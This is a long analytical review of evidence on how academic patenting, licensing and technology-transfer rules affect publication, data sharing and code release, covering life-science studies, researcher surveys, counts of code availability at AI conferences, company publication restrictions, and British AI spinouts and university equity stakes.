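Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2006), in *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality, and Direction*, followed 3,862 life scientists who made their careers at American universities and public research institutes. The scientists came from a random draw of 12,000 people with doctorates in fields relevant to biotechnology, such as biochemistry and microbiology. The study recorded their papers and patents between 1968 and 1999. Only 473 of the 3,862, about 12 percent, patented anything, and most of those had one or two patents.

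Scientists who had applied for a patent published about 48 percent more papers a year than those who had not, after adjusting for field, experience and employer. But patenters were already more productive before they patented, and they tended to patent just after an unusually productive year. A scientist whose output was one standard deviation above normal in one year was about 20 percent more likely to apply for a first patent the next year. Papers from earlier years made little difference. Azoulay and colleagues therefore think that patents and papers come from the same burst of discovery, and that few established scientists patent simply to profit from their reputations.

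To correct for this selection, they estimated how likely each scientist was to patent in each year, given her recent record, and gave more weight to scientists who patented when that was unlikely or didn't when it was likely. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that patenting has no effect on how much anyone publishes.

| | Scientists who patent | Scientists who don't | Papers each writes next year |
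|---|---|---|---|
| Had a strong year | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| Had a quiet year | 5 | 95 | 2 |

The 25 patenters average 3.6 papers and the 175 others average 2.9, so patenting appears to increase publishing. But one in five scientists who had a strong year patented, compared with one in twenty who had a quiet year. Counting each patenter with a strong year five times and each with a quiet year twenty times brings the patenters' average to 3 papers. The same correction gives the others an average of 3, so the false gap disappears.

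In the real data, the correction cut the gap from 48 to about 27 percent. Comparing scientists only with their own earlier records gave about 22 percent. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the true effect lies between these two estimates. They consider 22 percent too low because the year before a first patent is usually a productive one, which makes later years look worse by comparison. They think 27 percent is probably too high because the weights rely on the records, which mostly don't capture talent or ambition.

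It is safer to conclude that patenting did not reduce the number of papers these scientists published than that it increased the number. Patenting might well raise output, since it introduces scientists to companies that have money, equipment and interesting problems. But some discoveries lead to a patent and then to five years of papers, while others lead to only one paper, and a scientist's earlier record doesn't show which kind of discovery will come next.

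Other researchers have mostly found the same. Breschi, Lissoni and Montobbio (2008) studied 592 Italian professors, comparing inventors with similar colleagues who had not patented. The inventors published more and better papers, and published more after patenting than before. The closest study to AI is by Ajay Agrawal and Rebecca Henderson, who followed 236 academics in MIT's mechanical and electrical engineering departments for 15 years. Patenting made no difference to how much they published. MIT's electrical engineering department includes computer science, so this is some evidence that the result isn't limited to biology. However, a few researchers have found a fall in output among the small minority of academics who repeatedly commercialise their work.

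Patenting did change what the life scientists worked on. After a first patent, the share of their papers with a company co-author rose by 29 percent, and the words in their titles became about 9 percent more like those of other patenting scientists. Azoulay and colleagues reported no effect on the quality of the papers in 2006 and a weak positive effect in the version they published in 2009. A similar shift in AI would not show up in a count of papers, but it would probably favour capability research, because a company is more likely to have a use for a cheaper training method than for a test of whether its model conceals things.

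The count also excludes scientists who leave academia. Azoulay and colleagues treated scientists as having left if they published nothing for five years or began to publish almost entirely from a company, and adjusted their estimates to describe what would have happened if everyone had stayed. Scientists who applied for a patent were about 35 percent more likely to leave in the following year, though this estimate is uncertain. By design, the headline result therefore omits the considerable loss of openness when, for example, a machine learning professor files a patent, joins a company and never publishes again.

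The patent records also show that academics sometimes bypass the university. Companies owned 342 of the 1,372 patents, and shared only 31 of those 342 with a university.

### Licensing at Stanford

*Striking the Balance* (Reinmuth, 2025), an article in a Stanford law journal, dealt with selection differently, by studying only people who had reported an invention to Stanford's technology transfer office. The sample was about 2,700 inventors who first reported an invention between 2001 and 2013, about 30 percent of whom obtained a licence. At least nine in ten inventors in both the licensed and unlicensed groups had at least one patent, so the comparison mostly reflects the effect of licensing rather than patenting.

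Five years after first disclosing an invention, scientists who had licensed it published about 0.6 more papers a year than those who never licensed anything, a 26 percent increase over the usual rate of 2.3. Reinmuth suggests that the increase comes from sponsored research and from ideas that scientists pick up from companies.

Reinmuth tested whether the effect appeared only because licensees were better scientists. The effect vanished when she gave every inventor a random disclosure year. Most of it came from inventors who had not already won a grant from one of three large federal agencies, the opposite of what one would expect if established stars were responsible.

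These tests make it less likely that licensees were always more productive, but they don't address the possibility that a good invention both attracts a licensee and leads to more papers. That effect would also start at the real disclosure date and disappear if a random date were used instead. Inventors without federal grants may often be young, and a first big result would raise their output the most. Reinmuth also found that licensees' co-authors gained even more papers than the licensees did, and suggests that company money spreads through a laboratory and its collaborators, but co-authors who share a productive topic would show the same pattern. She acknowledges that the groups could still differ in unobserved ways, and that universities outside a technology hub may not see the same gains.

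The licensing result is still useful for AI because it includes software and doesn't depend on strong patents. If a company licensed the ordering program and then paid for two more doctoral students, the group would probably publish more papers. Reinmuth has no data on whether the group would also publish the code for those papers.

### Citations after a patent is granted

The number of papers a scientist writes doesn't show whether other people can build on them. *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?* (Murray and Stern, 2005) studies this with patent-paper pairs, in which a patent and a paper cover the same result. The paper usually appears long before the patent is granted. Harvard applied for the patent on its cancer-prone mouse in June 1984, the paper appeared that October, and the patent was granted in April 1988. Scientists could therefore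 read the paper for three and a half years before a patent was in force. At the time, American patent applications stayed secret until the patent issued, so many readers wouldn't have known that one was coming.

Murray and Stern examined all 340 research articles that *Nature Biotechnology* published from 1997 to 1999. They searched for patents by the same authors and institutions, and read the patents' abstracts and claims to see whether any covered the same result. By October 2003, 169 of the articles had a paired patent, granted on average about three years after the article was published. They then counted how often each article was cited in each year up to 2002.

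Murray and Stern measured how each patented article's citations changed when its patent issued, and used the unpatented articles to allow for the way citations normally rise and fall with age. A simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading because authors may patent their best work, and the patented articles did receive about 15 to 18 percent more citations in their first few years. Murray and Stern also asked a patent lawyer to review 34 of the unpatented articles, and the lawyer judged 27 clearly patentable. This suggests that the two groups of articles reported similar work and that their authors made different choices about patenting it.

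After a patent was granted, citations to the paper were 9 to 17 percent lower than expected. Murray and Stern interpret this to mean that between one in eleven and one in six researchers who would have built on the paper may have done something else. The gap grew over time. By the fourth year, citations were more than a quarter below their level before the grant, although the estimates for single years are imprecise. The fall was concentrated in articles with no company author. Murray and Stern suggest that readers already expect companies to patent their work but are surprised by a patent on a university paper.

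Citations still fell by 14 to 17 percent after a patent grant when Murray and Stern compared only patented articles, whose grants came at different times after publication. They made this comparison because patented papers might be the kind that attract early attention and then fade. The fall in citations may overstate the fall in use, since a scientist worried about infringement might use a method without mentioning it.

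With Kenneth Huang, Fiona Murray later studied 4,270 patents on human genes and again found a modest fall in the public research that followed. The fall was larger when the patent was broad, when a private company owned it and when the gene had commercial potential.

Licensing seems to have the opposite effect to patenting. Thompson, Ziedonis and Mowery (2018), in *University licensing and the flow of scientific knowledge*, used records of invention disclosures, patents and licences at the University of California from 1997 to 2007, and matched patents to papers statistically through the inventors' names. They found that licensing modestly increased citations to the related papers. Other scientists may take a licence as a sign that a line of research is promising, or the licensee's own scientists may publish on it. Both effects are possible because a patent can discourage people from using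 a result, while a licence can draw attention to it.

Critics of university patents worry most about research tools, the inventions that scientists use to make other discoveries. A patent on a laboratory technique can stop every experiment that needs it, whereas a patent on a drug leaves scientists free to study the disease. Murray and Stern expected a larger fall in citations for tools and didn't find one, though they identified tools only by the patent office's broad categories. Thompson and colleagues defined research tools precisely enough to study them separately. Most AI methods are research tools by any definition. The ordering method is useful only for training other models, so if patents on tools do more harm, a patent on it would be among the most harmful. But the courts' doubts about AI patents reduce the danger, as does the difficulty of catching a group that ignored the patent.

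### What scientists say about delay and refusal

Surveys can reveal things that publication records don't show, such as unsubmitted papers and unanswered emails. The best known are by David Blumenthal, Eric Campbell and colleagues at Harvard Medical School, who published a survey of life scientists in 1997 and one of geneticists in 2002. John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen later surveyed a random sample of about 2,000 biomedical researchers.

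| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and colleagues (1997) | 2,167 life scientists at 50 leading American universities | Delaying a paper by more than six months in the past three years | 20% had done so |
| Blumenthal and colleagues (1997) | The same people | Refusing to share results with another academic in the past three years | 9% had done so |
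| Campbell and colleagues (2002) | About 1,200 academic geneticists | Requests for data or materials behind a published paper | 10% of requests refused; 47% of people who asked had met a refusal |
| Walsh, Cho and Cohen | Biomedical researchers, for 2003–04 | Requests for research materials | 18% of requests refused; about half of academics had met a refusal within two years |
| Walsh, Cho and Cohen | The same people | Abandoning a project because of someone else's patent | Nobody had done so |

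Blumenthal's question covered delays for several reasons, including filing a patent, negotiating a licence, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of unwelcome results, so the 20 percent does not measure the effect of technology transfer alone. But scientists who were commercialising their research were more likely to report a delay, as were those with company funding, whose contracts often allow delays.

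People's memories and their wish to look good affect these numbers. In Campbell's survey, 47 percent of the geneticists who had asked for something remembered a refusal, but only 12 percent of geneticists said that they had refused anyone. Scientists more likely forget the requests they ignored and remember the ones that others ignored, though a few people could have turned down many requests. The 20 percent who admitted to a long delay may be an undercount for the same reason.

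Some of the rise in refusals from 10 to 18 percent may also come from surveying different groups, because the first figure is for geneticists in the late 1990s and the second is for biomedical researchers in general.

Walsh, Cho and Cohen also asked why people refused requests. Academics mostly said that sharing took too much effort or that they needed to protect their own future papers, while company scientists mentioned commercial value more often. Fewer than half of the requests involved a formal agreement between institutions, and these agreements seldom broke down, although 11 percent of the negotiated ones took more than a month. By contrast, agricultural biologists surveyed at four universities complained that the agreements their own institutions required had slowed a lively exchange of research tools.

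Patents did stop some work in genetic testing. Mildred Cho and colleagues interviewed 122 directors of American genetic testing laboratories. Almost two thirds had heard from a patent owner or licensee about possible infringement, and 30 had stopped offering at least one test, including about a quarter of the university laboratories. These laboratories advertise their tests and charge for most of them, so patent owners can find them and have a reason to pursue them. An academic group that trains a model with a patented method without publicizing it is much harder for a patent owner to detect.

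Surveys of scientists are hard to reconcile with Murray and Stern's finding that a paper is cited less after a related patent issues. Walsh, Cho and Cohen found that few scientists knew whether anyone had patented the things they used, and even fewer tried to find out. Readers who don't know about a patent have no obvious reason to cite the paper less. Herder, in *Choice Patents*, notes this disagreement and points to material transfer agreements as the more likely cause of delay. Such agreements could explain some of the fall in citations if universities and their licensees become stricter about supplying materials once a patent issues. A few well-informed laboratories might also account for much of the fall, or Murray and Stern's comparison may not have removed all the differences between patented and unpatented work. The surveys may also undercount the projects that patents deter, because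 a scientist who never began a project for fear of a patent may not count it as abandoned.

### How secrecy differs between fields

Hong and Walsh (2009), in *For Money or Glory?*, found that academic secrecy had grown over time, most of all among experimental biologists. In 1998 only 13 percent of experimental biologists felt safe discussing their current work with everyone in their area. Secrecy was most closely related to the fear that somebody else would publish first. Industry funding was associated with more secrecy, but scientists who worked directly with industry scientists tended to be less secretive.

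Patenting was associated with more secrecy among mathematicians and physicists, but not among experimental biologists. The link therefore appears in two fields that are closer to AI than biology, which supplies most of the evidence. One possible reason is that a biologist can describe a finding without handing over the cells or animals a rival would need to repeat it, while a mathematician who explains an idea has disclosed all of it. The ordering method is similar to the mathematician's idea because a competent listener could rebuild it from a conversation. But people who patent in mathematics are unusual, and they may have been more guarded before they patented anything.

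Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *Sharing Among Competing Researchers*, surveyed bio-scientists in Germany and Britain about answering a colleague's request for information or materials and about presenting new results at an open meeting. In both situations, scientists shared less when they faced more competition, as the theory of priority predicts.

*Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results* reports the widest survey, in which Thursby and colleagues (2018) asked 7,103 academics in nine fields whether they disclosed results before publishing them. In seven fields, most did. Those who did wanted feedback, credit and collaborators, and some hoped to discourage others from working on the same problem. Thursby and colleagues attributed about 70 percent of the differences between fields to respondents' beliefs about their field's norms, competition and commercial opportunities.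 Some who presented results early left out the crucial part.

According to Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication*, only about 40 percent of computer scientists said they shared results before final publication, compared with 55 percent of engineers and higher shares in the purer sciences. The low figure doesn't mean that computer science is a closed field, since it is known for posting papers online. Conferences probably explain part of the difference. Computer scientists often publish at a conference a few months after finishing their work, so they have less need to disclose results early than biologists, who may wait a year or more for a journal.

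None of these surveys sampled AI researchers as a group, so the 40 percent figure is the closest available estimate. It covers everyone from database specialists to theorists, and machine-learning groups, which now routinely post preprints, might well answer differently.

### How patenters can publish more and still hold things back

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because delaying papers barely changes the number published per year. Suppose a laboratory finishes three papers a year and starts holding each one back for six months while the university files for a patent. It publishes half as many papers as usual in the first year, then three a year again, each six months late. Over ten years the total falls by only 5 percent. If the patents also bring in money for another student, the laboratory will probably publish more than before.

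Delays can also affect many scientists but only a small share of papers. The life scientists whom Azoulay and colleagues followed averaged 1.7 papers a year, or about five in three years. If a fifth of them had each delayed one paper in that time, only about 4 percent of their papers would have been late. This estimate combines two different samples, and some scientists surely delayed more than one paper, but it shows that Blumenthal's 20 percent is compatible with most papers appearing fairly promptly.

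A six-month delay in publication harms readers far more in machine learning than in most of biology. By then other groups may have published the same method or a better one, and the late paper may be of little use. A study that found no fall in the number of AI papers would be weak evidence that technology transfer does no harm in the field, because papers could still be coming out late.

A publication count also doesn't distinguish complete papers from incomplete ones. If the professor publishes the ordering method but keeps the data and the best settings for a future company, the paper still adds one to her count. The National Research Council's *Managing University Intellectual Property in the Public Interest* (2011), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, accepts that scientists probably leave out details others would need to use their work, but says that nobody has studied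 this systematically. Rivalry between scientists could cause these omissions as easily as patents could.

Even so, the committee concluded that commercial activity had not seriously harmed universities' core work of producing and spreading knowledge. It found little evidence that patenting academics published less or that concern for intellectual property caused more than modest delays. It thought worries about delay had faded partly because universities had standardised the terms they accept from sponsors. The one problem it thought needed action was scientists' difficulty in getting research materials from one another. It also warned that patents may have caused little trouble only because academics ignored them and owners seldom complained, which could change if owners became more aggressive.

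Reinmuth goes further than the committee and treats licensing as a benefit to research. The committee's position has better support because it depends only on the finding that patenters don't publish less, which several groups have reached by different methods. Reinmuth's position depends on licensing causing the extra papers, but the evidence for that is a comparison at one university, and a run of good ideas could also explain them.

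Both positions are about papers, but the committee's one serious complaint was about the other things scientists need in order to use a paper. In AI these are code, data and weights. They are easy to copy, which ought to make effort a weaker excuse for not sharing them, but someone still has to clean up the code, document the data and answer questions from strangers, and the student who could do it may already be working on the next paper. If AI researchers resemble the biologists in Walsh, Cho and Cohen's survey, many of their refusals to share will have little to do with the technology transfer office. It would be useful to ask AI researchers what they withheld from their last paper, and whether the reason was a patent, a sponsor, a planned company, a fear of misuse or a lack of time.

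## How openly AI research is published

Openness is easier to measure in AI than in the life sciences because AI groups put code and model weights on public websites and link to them from their papers. Economists and computer scientists can therefore count releases instead of asking researchers what they withheld. These counts show that sharing code became normal in AI over the past decade, although many links don't provide everything a reader would need. Several studies compare universities with companies, but none compares universities with different ownership rules.

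### Code and data in conference papers

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count, covering all 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer yes-or-no questions about the text of each paper, such as whether it linked to its code. They excluded theoretical papers, leaving 52,328 with experiments. They also labelled 160 random papers by hand, and the model's answers about code matched theirs in 93 percent of cases.

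| Share of papers with experiments that | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to code | 13% | 69% |
| Use a public data set | 68% | 91% |
| Do both | 11% | 64% |
| Do neither | 29% | 4% |

Labelling errors of that size couldn't produce the rise from 13 to 69 percent in the share of papers with code. But the conferences also grew tenfold, so the number of papers without code rose from about 900 in 2014 to about 3,500 in 2024.

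In the figures for data, a paper counts as using open data if it relies on a well-known public data set, even if the group keeps everything else private. The ordering paper would count as sharing both code and data if it linked to the program and tested it on a public data set, even if the reordered data stayed private. Links to code also count if they are broken or lead to only part of the code.

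Coakley and colleagues estimate that outsiders could reproduce 64 percent of the 2024 papers, up from 28 percent in 2014. They relied on success rates from an earlier replication study instead of trying to reproduce the papers themselves. That study had reproduced 6 of 7 papers that shared code and data, and 5 of 15 that shared only data. They applied those rates to the 2024 papers, of which 64 percent shared both and 27 percent used public data without sharing code. Because the rates come from only 22 papers, the true figure could be quite different.

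The count also provides some evidence on whether formal rules make people share. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist for authors in 2019, and three of the other conferences followed. At NeurIPS, the share of papers linking to code rose by 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.9 points a year after it. The share describing the hardware rose by 0.8 points a year before the checklist and 11.7 points a year after it. Authors can describe their hardware in a sentence, while releasing code takes days of work, which may explain why the checklist affected only the hardware descriptions. Authors can also choose conferences partly by their requirements, which makes the comparison less reliable.

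University ownership rules probably changed much less between 2014 and 2024 than code sharing, which rose fivefold. The rules didn't prevent this rise, but they could have slowed it.

### Links that lead to no code

In *Position*, a paper arguing for better checks on published results, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) examined 55,377 papers from 2021 to 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and two computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. They tried to copy each paper's linked code repository, then used a small language model to look for code that trains or tests the method.

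About half of the papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024 passed a check for shared code. About one in five of the repositories that could be copied held neither of the two kinds of code the check covered, and some contained only a short description. Some repositories still say "code coming soon" more than a year later. An earlier count, based only on links in abstracts, found code for 20 percent of papers at the same three conferences. Estimates for 2024 are therefore 20, 50 or 69 percent, depending mostly on what counts as sharing.

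Hicsonmez and colleagues report that code sharing fell in 2025 at all five conferences after several years of growth. The table gives percentages calculated from their counts for each conference's 2025 edition and the previous one, which was in 2023 for ICCV (held every other year) and 2024 for the rest.

| Conference, with month held in 2025 | Training or test code | Training code | Model weights |
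|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR (April) | 53 → 53 | 49 → 47 | 22 → 23 |
| CVPR (June) | 46 → 44 | 43 → 39 | 29 → 26 |
| ICML (July) | 44 → 44 | 41 → 39 | 16 → 16 |
| ICCV (October) | 48 → 41 | 46 → 35 | 30 → 25 |
| NeurIPS (December) | 51 → 49 | 47 → 36 | 21 → 17 |

The share of papers with any code fell at three of the five conferences, was flat at ICLR and rose very slightly at ICML. The share with training code, which a reader needs to repeat the work from the start, fell at all five. The 49 percent of NeurIPS papers listed as having any code may be too high. Only 36 percent had training code and 39 percent had test code, which implies that just 54 percent of the papers with either kind had both, compared with 81 to 85 percent at the other four conferences.

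Some of the fall may be temporary. Hicsonmez and colleagues collected their citation counts in January 2026, and if they copied the repositories around then, NeurIPS authors had had only a few weeks since the conference to upload their code. The drops were by far the largest at the two conferences held latest in the year. But timing doesn't explain why the drop was larger at CVPR than at ICML, which met a month later. Repeating the count now would show whether the 2025 papers have reached the level of earlier years.

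About one in five papers at the 2025 conferences came with model weights, a much smaller share than came with code. Many papers don't produce a model worth sharing, so the share without weights is not a measure of secrecy.

Papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without. Groups may release code mainly for their best work, so the code didn't necessarily cause the extra citations. The theory of priority predicts that researchers get most of their credit from the paper alone. If releasing code caused even some of the extra citations, the theory underestimates the credit researchers get from it.

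Hicsonmez and colleagues give three common reasons for withholding code: the researchers had no time to tidy it, the person who wrote it has left, or a company won't allow its release. They don't list patents or technology transfer offices. Their list is based on their own experience, not a survey, and two of the three coauthors work at a company, so they may not have seen much of what happens inside universities. Still, the biologists whom Walsh, Cho and Cohen surveyed also gave the effort of sharing as a reason.

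### Academic and company papers compared

For several years the standard finding was that companies share less code. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that industry-only teams at NeurIPS were about 32 percent less likely to release code than academic-only teams. They sampled 565 papers, but the figure comes from the 94 that presented new models, the latest from 2021.

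The 32 percent is a difference in percentage points. About 81 percent of all-academic teams released their code, or odds of about 4.4 to 1. In a regression that adjusted for publication year, the odds for all-company teams were 22 percent as high, which corresponds to a release rate of about 49 percent. This estimate is very uncertain because there were so few papers. The 95 percent range for the company rate runs from about 19 to 80 percent, so the gap could be very large or almost nothing.

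Coakley and colleagues found no systematic difference between academic papers and papers with at least one company author in how often they documented seven items: code, public data, how the data were split, pseudocode, hardware, software versions and the experimental setup. They compared the two groups on each item for each conference and year. Company-affiliated papers documented the item more often in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, with one tie, a difference that could easily be chance. Academic papers were ahead until 2017, and company-affiliated papers have been ahead since 2018.

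The two studies conflict less than these results suggest, because most of the seven items don't measure openness about code. On code alone, academic papers still led at nearly every conference in every year from 2022 to 2024. Company-affiliated papers led overall because they more often described things like data splits and hardware. The tally also records only which group led, not by how much, so it can't show whether the gap in code has narrowed since 2021.

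The studies also define a company paper differently. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the rate for a team made up entirely of company staff. Coakley and colleagues counted any paper with at least one company author, which includes a doctoral student's paper with a co-author from her summer internship. University habits and university ownership may well determine what happens to the code of such a paper.

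Coakley and colleagues suggest another explanation, that companies now hold back their most valuable work. The papers they still send to conferences may be close to academic research, done by people with academic habits on methods that no longer give the company an advantage. If so, the papers companies publish could become more open even as companies become more secretive overall.

Many university groups work with companies, so the publication habits of mixed academic and company teams matter here. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied about 9,250 AI papers. All of them had public code, so the sample can't be used to compare how often each type of team releases code. Most of the papers first appeared as preprints, and 23.2 percent of those by academic teams were later fully published, compared with 14.3 percent of those by mixed teams and 4.7 percent of those by company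 teams. These percentages look low for a field that publishes mainly at conferences, so the data may have missed some conference papers.

Company teams provided more documentation and examples with their code. Academics maintained theirs about as well and, on some measures, answered users' questions faster. Mixed teams chose topics similar to those of company teams. Azoulay and colleagues found a similar shift in topics among life scientists who patented. A university group that starts working with a company may therefore stay open about its code but choose different problems.

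### What companies no longer publish

Coakley and colleagues found that the share of conference papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has declined since. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers at ten AI conferences for company funders. The share with company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022, the last year of their data. These are minimum figures, because authors don't always name their funders.

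Companies' share of papers can fall even if they publish as many papers as before. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the company share could have fallen by more than 40 percent without any drop in the number of company papers. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies may be moving to their own publication channels, which would lower the share without making the work secret.

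What companies have told their staff is more direct evidence of secrecy. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), an article by the directors of Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that Google DeepMind no longer publishes the technical details of its leading models and has introduced six-month embargoes on papers and a stricter internal review. It also reports that Meta has made drastic cuts to FAIR, its fundamental research laboratory, which used to publish a great deal. The directors were arguing for more investment in universities, so they had a reason to stress the contrast between universities and companies.

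The restrictions also cover what staff say in public. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind employees in London are frustrated with legally binding limits on what they can say. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish about their models, because they worry that findings could reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

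This affects universities because academics depend on companies for the largest models. Besiroglu and colleagues found that academic laboratories produced about 65 percent of the most compute-intensive notable models in the early 2010s and only about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, only one came solely from academic institutions. Companies therefore mostly decide whether the weights of such models become public, and university rules have little effect.

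This probably hinders safety research more than capability research. A group can test the ordering method on a small model it trains itself, but to find out whether a leading commercial model conceals things from its users, it needs access to that model. The company can attach publication conditions to any access beyond what ordinary customers get. If a university agrees to such conditions, they could delay the paper even if the technology transfer office has no interest in the result.

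### Responsible-AI papers in patents and repositories

None of these studies separates safety research from other AI research. The nearest measure is in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* by Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024). They used a language model to select, from about 175,000 papers from 2015 to 2022, those whose abstracts were closest to one of 25 keywords. Fewer than half the keywords came from the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risks, and the researchers added the rest to cover sustainability, governance and accountability. The search gave 1,747 papers on five topics. They then looked for US patents citing each paper and code repositories linked to it.

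| Topic | Papers | Cited by a patent | Linked to a repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 4.8% | 47.4% |
| Privacy | 538 | 7.4% | 52.6% |
| Accountability | 318 | 2.8% | 41.5% |
| Explainability | 219 | 5.5% | 55.3% |
| Sustainability | 115 | 7.8% | 52.2% |

Overall, 97 papers (5.6 percent) were cited by patents and 860 (49 percent) had a public code repository. Of the papers cited by patents, 63 (65 percent) had public code, compared with 48 percent of the rest. If commercial interest made researchers hide their code, we would expect the papers cited by patents to have the lower share. But these papers were also much better known, with roughly a third of all the academic citations, and well-known papers attract both repositories and patent citations.

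The repository figures are probably too high. Septiandri and colleagues added papers to their collection from a website that lists only papers with code, and dropped papers with few citations. The website also includes code that other people wrote to implement a paper's method, so a paper can have a repository even if its authors released nothing.

The patent figures have a different problem. A patent that cites a paper may belong to a company that has never dealt with the university, and the citations came more than eight years after the paper on average. The 5.6 percent therefore shows how often this research is useful to inventors, not how often a technology transfer office protected it. The low figure fits the idea that these offices would leave most safety work alone, but it is only weak evidence for it.

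The topics are also only loosely related to safety. Fairness papers, for example, examine whether a system treats groups of people differently, and sustainability papers deal partly with the energy that AI uses. A test of whether a model conceals information might fall under accountability or explainability, or it might not match any of the keywords. The data stop in 2022, so they leave out nearly all the research on the chatbots that followed.

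Septiandri and colleagues say that papers on responsible AI reach patents and repositories less often than papers in other fields, citing combined rates of 16.9 percent for computer vision and 18.7 percent for language processing. These rates are hard to reconcile with their table, where the repository rates alone are more than twice as high. The comparison may hold for patents, but it shouldn't count as evidence that safety researchers share less code.

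### What a test of university rules would need

All of these studies record where the authors work or who paid them, but none records their university's policy. An academic paper from ETH Zurich, where authors can release their own code, counts the same as one from College Park, where many need a waiver. If 69 percent of papers already link to code, university rules can be responsible for at most part of the remaining 31 percent. That limit doesn't apply to data, weights, incomplete code or papers that were never published.

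The best test would follow universities that changed their rules. College Park introduced its blanket waiver in December 2023, and Minnesota amended its software policy in December 2025. A researcher could collect AI papers from each university for a few years before and after the change, and measure how many had working code released and how long the release took.

The share of papers linking to code rose by five to six percentage points a year across the field, so a university would probably look about ten points more open two years after adopting a new policy even if the policy changed nothing. To measure the policy's effect, a researcher would need to compare the university with similar ones whose rules stayed the same, as in the studies of professor's privilege.

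*Open Access Policy* (2015) compared the online archives of universities with and without a rule requiring staff to deposit their papers, and used regression to find which policy clauses were associated with higher deposit rates and faster deposits. The same approach could show whether requiring a technology transfer office to approve releases, or letting researchers choose their own licence, affects how openly AI research is published.

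By a standard rule of thumb, a study would need about 340 papers from before a rule change and 340 from after it to detect a rise from 69 to 79 percent, and about 1,400 from each period to detect a rise from 69 to 74 percent. Even a strong department may publish only one or two hundred papers a year at the main conferences, so a study of one university would detect only a large effect. Pooling ten or twenty universities would help, if enough of them have changed their rules at known dates. The study would also need a way to assign papers with authors from several universities, such as counting only the first author's university.

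Nobody appears to have compared how openly universities with different technology transfer policies publish AI research, but much of the data already exists. Coakley and colleagues have published their results for each paper, including whether it links to code, and list a breakdown by type of institution among the next steps. The comparison would also need the name of each university and the date and content of its policy.

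Even a good measure of openness would miss papers that a university delayed or that researchers never wrote. Technology transfer offices have better information on delay, because they know when researchers reported an invention and when the university filed for a patent. Comparing those dates with the date of the first preprint would show how long AI papers are delayed. Invention reports are confidential, so a university would have to make the comparison itself or give a researcher access, as Stanford did for Reinmuth's study of licensing.

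## Spinout numbers, equity stakes and licence terms

Universities keep invention reports confidential, but British companies have to file details of their shareholders with the national register, Companies House, so outsiders can work out how much of a spinout its university owns. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Spotlight on Spinouts 2026* (2026) does this with data from Dealroom, a company that tracks startups. It shows how many AI founders have a link to their university and what share of the company the university takes, but it does not cover papers or code.

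### How many AI companies are spinouts

British universities have produced 2,025 spinouts since 2010, and about 900 of them have raised venture capital. These include 187 AI companies, together worth £8.4 billion. Spinouts make up 17 percent of Britain's venture-backed AI startups, compared with 43 percent in life sciences, 56 percent in quantum technology and 58 percent in photonics. The AI figures imply that Britain has about 1,100 venture-backed AI startups, roughly 900 of which are not spinouts.

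The Royal Academy of Engineering attributes the high shares in photonics and quantum technology to the specialised equipment and intellectual property that founders get from academic laboratories. AI founders can rent computers and rewrite code, so they need the university less. The low share in AI could mean that most AI founders come from industry, or that many academics start AI companies without involving their university. Dealroom's count can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't show how many of the other 900 companies have academic founders.

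The 17 percent also depends on the definition of a spinout. The Academy counts any company that grew out of university research, even if the university has no shares in it and no formal agreement with it, so some of the 187 may have no licence. But this year's edition leaves out two AI companies that earlier editions included, the video generator Synthesia and the cybersecurity firm Darktrace. Their universities or the companies themselves confirmed that they don't fit the official Higher Education Statistics Agency (HESA) definition.

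HESA's definition of a spinout covers companies that exploit intellectual property from within the university. Ulrichsen and Roupakia (2024) explain in *Spinning out Success* that it excludes student startups because students in Britain usually own what they create. HESA puts staff companies that don't use university intellectual property in a separate category. If the student in the example studied in Britain and the university didn't employ her, she could build a company on the ordering method without it being counted as a spinout.

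The 187 AI companies are also a mixed group. The sector counts add up to 1,117, but only about 900 companies have venture capital, so many must be counted in more than one sector. Some of the AI money goes to companies such as Ultromics, which analyses heart scans, and Chemify, which uses AI to make drugs. Patents matter much more to these companies than they would to a company selling the ordering method. PolyAI, a Cambridge spinout that sells conversational AI to businesses and raised £69 million in 2025, is more similar to such a company.

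Spinouts based in Britain gained little from the investment boom in 2025, raising £1.3 billion, 12 percent less than in 2020. Venture funding for other British technology startups grew by 46 percent in a year, which the Royal Academy of Engineering attributes to AI and a recovery in financial technology. *The UK mustn’t stifle overseas investment in bioscience spin-outs* (Lane, 2026) cites a Dealroom forecast that spinouts will raise a record £4.3 billion in 2026. Some of the apparent tripling may come from counting different companies, since including spinouts based abroad would raise the 2025 total to about £2.2 billion.

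### How to measure a university's stake

A university usually receives its shares in return for intellectual property rather than cash. Its stake shrinks when investors buy new shares, because the total number of shares rises while the university's holding stays the same. In an invented example, a new company gives 750 shares to its founders and 250 to the university, which therefore owns 25%. When an investor later buys 250 new shares, the university's stake falls to 20%.

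| | Shares | Stake at formation | Stake after the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 750 | 75% | 60% |
| University | 250 | 25% | 20% |
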